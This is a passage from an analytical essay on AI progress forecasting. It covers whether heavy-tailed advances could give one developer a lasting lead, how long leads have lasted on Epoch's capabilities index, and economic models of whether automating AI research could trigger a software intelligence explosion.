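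A heavy tail makes a smooth past a less reliable guide for forecasters who extend trends. Suppose a field has produced 100 advances and will produce another 100, with sizes drawn from the same distribution. The chance that the largest of all 200 is in the new set is one half, whatever the distribution. The chance that the new set contains an advance at least twice as large as the old record is about 2% for exponential sizes, 20% for a Pareto with a = 2 and 30% for a Pareto with a = 1.2. With a = 1.2, a trend forecast would usually be roughly right but occasionally far too low.

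Two things lower the shares in the table for AI. First, training compute grows much more steadily than new methods are discovered, and if compute supplies half of all progress, every share halves. Second, many measures of AI progress are logarithmic, which thins the tail. But the only row based on AI data is the lognormal one, and it describes gains on single benchmarks, so nobody knows which row fits AI progress as a whole.

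### From a large advance to a lasting lead

The argument that one developer could dominate combines three claims: advances are very unequal in size, a large one arrives suddenly, and whoever finds it stays ahead. Each can be true without the others. For example, the transformer was probably the largest advance in training efficiency of the past decade, but much of its benefit appeared gradually as models grew. Google researchers also published the design, so Google's competitors built on it too.

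A lasting lead also requires that rivals cannot copy the advance or find a substitute. Yudkowsky suggests that other groups could not simply build their own AlphaGo Zero because Google had chips they could not buy and DeepMind may have had unusual skill in making published ideas work. Secrecy also makes copying harder. In data-science contests that kept entries secret, record holders kept setting records at a steady rate while everyone else fell behind. Overcoming Bias describes the feared outcome as a small team that shares little, gains a large share of world income and keeps it for an important length of time.

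Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a rough idea of how long leads have lasted. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, but no later model in the mid-2026 data held it for as long as four months. These are the leads of single models, not companies, because a developer often replaces its own record holder. They also leave out anything a company had built but not released.

The same data show how long rivals would need to match a large step. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 stood about 7.5 points above the best model from any other company. Rivals improving by 14 points a year, the later pace of record-setting reasoning models, would reach that level in a little over six months. At 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, they would need 15 months. The time needed therefore depended heavily on how soon rivals learned to train their own reasoning models. Reaching o1's level would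 not have meant catching up with OpenAI, because OpenAI kept improving.

Rivals can sometimes make up for a missing idea with money and other ideas. Suppose one developer secretly finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 10. If its rivals increase their compute fivefold a year and the efficiency of their other methods threefold a year, they make up the difference in about 10 months. Making up a factor of 100 would take them about 20 months.

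Because lead time grows with the logarithm of the saving, a heavy tail in savings becomes a thin tail in lead times. If savings followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 (an invented figure), the lead from one secret method would last three months on average, and only 1.7% of leads would exceed a year. This assumes that progress continues at the same pace and that the leader gains nothing else from being ahead. Extra revenue, better staff or faster research would lengthen the lead.

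A developer can also lead in one area without leading in all of them. In Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks, meaning tasks so interdependent that splitting them among several systems would be very inefficient. Drexler's critics expect the tasks to be lumpy, partly because systems that learn a whole task at once have tended to beat systems built from separate parts. Hanson responds by pointing to the economics of firms, which grow large only where their activities need tight coordination. General-purpose language models look more like the broad systems the critics expected, but several companies sell them, so they haven't led to a single system for the world.

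### When AI does the research

AI systems that do AI research could change how many advances occur, how large they are, or only how quickly they arrive. Economic models of this process mostly concern speed.

Forethought's *Will AI R&amp;D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do all the work of human AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If better software makes these systems twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Progress then speeds up if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and slows down if ideas become so much harder to find that efficiency less than doubles. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has doubled about every six months, and compares this with past growth in research effort. It concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster, which favours acceleration.

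The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. A doubling every six months is a factor of 4 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, software then grew 1.3 to 2 times as fast as staff, above the threshold of 1. Gundlach and colleagues estimated software progress at a factor of 2.2 a year for 2012 to 2023, mostly from gains that grow with scale. Using their estimate, the ratio is 0.7 to 1.1. Staff numbers are also an incomplete measure of research effort, since experiments need compute as well. Counting compute would lower the ratio if compute had grown faster than staff.

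Cunningham and colleagues model the partial automation that exists already. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of AI capabilities keeps rising even when staff and compute stay fixed. For the algorithms themselves, the condition is

effect of A on new progress + (effect of C on new progress × effect of A on C) > 1.

A is the efficiency of algorithms and C is the capability of AI models. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The first term is usually well below 1, because past discoveries make new ones harder to find. The second term is the new loop, in which better algorithms make better models, which in turn help find better algorithms.

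They calculate that the loop sustains itself if one more point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though rising. If the elasticities stayed constant, a loop at 9/15, or 60%, of the required strength would still eventually multiply the growth in algorithmic efficiency from other sources by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

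AI Impacts wrote that this kind of feedback loop would not strictly be a jump, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but could look much like one. It doubted that the loop would be unusually strong, but said a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its view. Forethought has such a model, but the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests the condition does not yet hold.

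Neither model includes individual advances of different sizes. Forethought says its analysis does not depend on jumps in capability and treats many small steps as a smooth curve. Evidence for a heavy tail therefore neither supports nor undermines these forecasts, and a software explosion could happen even if every advance were the same size.

If automation only increased the number of attempts, the largest advance would grow in absolute terms but shrink as a share of the total. Under a Pareto distribution with a = 1.2, ten times as many advances would make the largest about seven times as big but lower its share from 43% to 29%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because experiments use scarce compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and AI researchers can produce more ideas more easily than they can get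 more chips.

Automation could also change which advances people find. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures. Gains in speed often have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. The parts that AI does not improve also limit the overall gain. When two processes each take half of the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole only 1.8 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that fade once the easy improvements have been made. On a chart, a spurt could look like one large advance even if it consisted of hundreds of small ones.

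Faster research could also create a large lead without any large advance. A developer's lead in capability is roughly its pace of progress multiplied by the time rivals need to follow. At 14 index points a year, a six-month lag gives a 7-point lead. If one developer automated its research and progressed ten times as fast, the same lag would give a 70-point lead, about twice the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Rivals with similar tools would speed up too, so the size of the lead would depend on how far apart in time the developers automated their research and how much compute each had.
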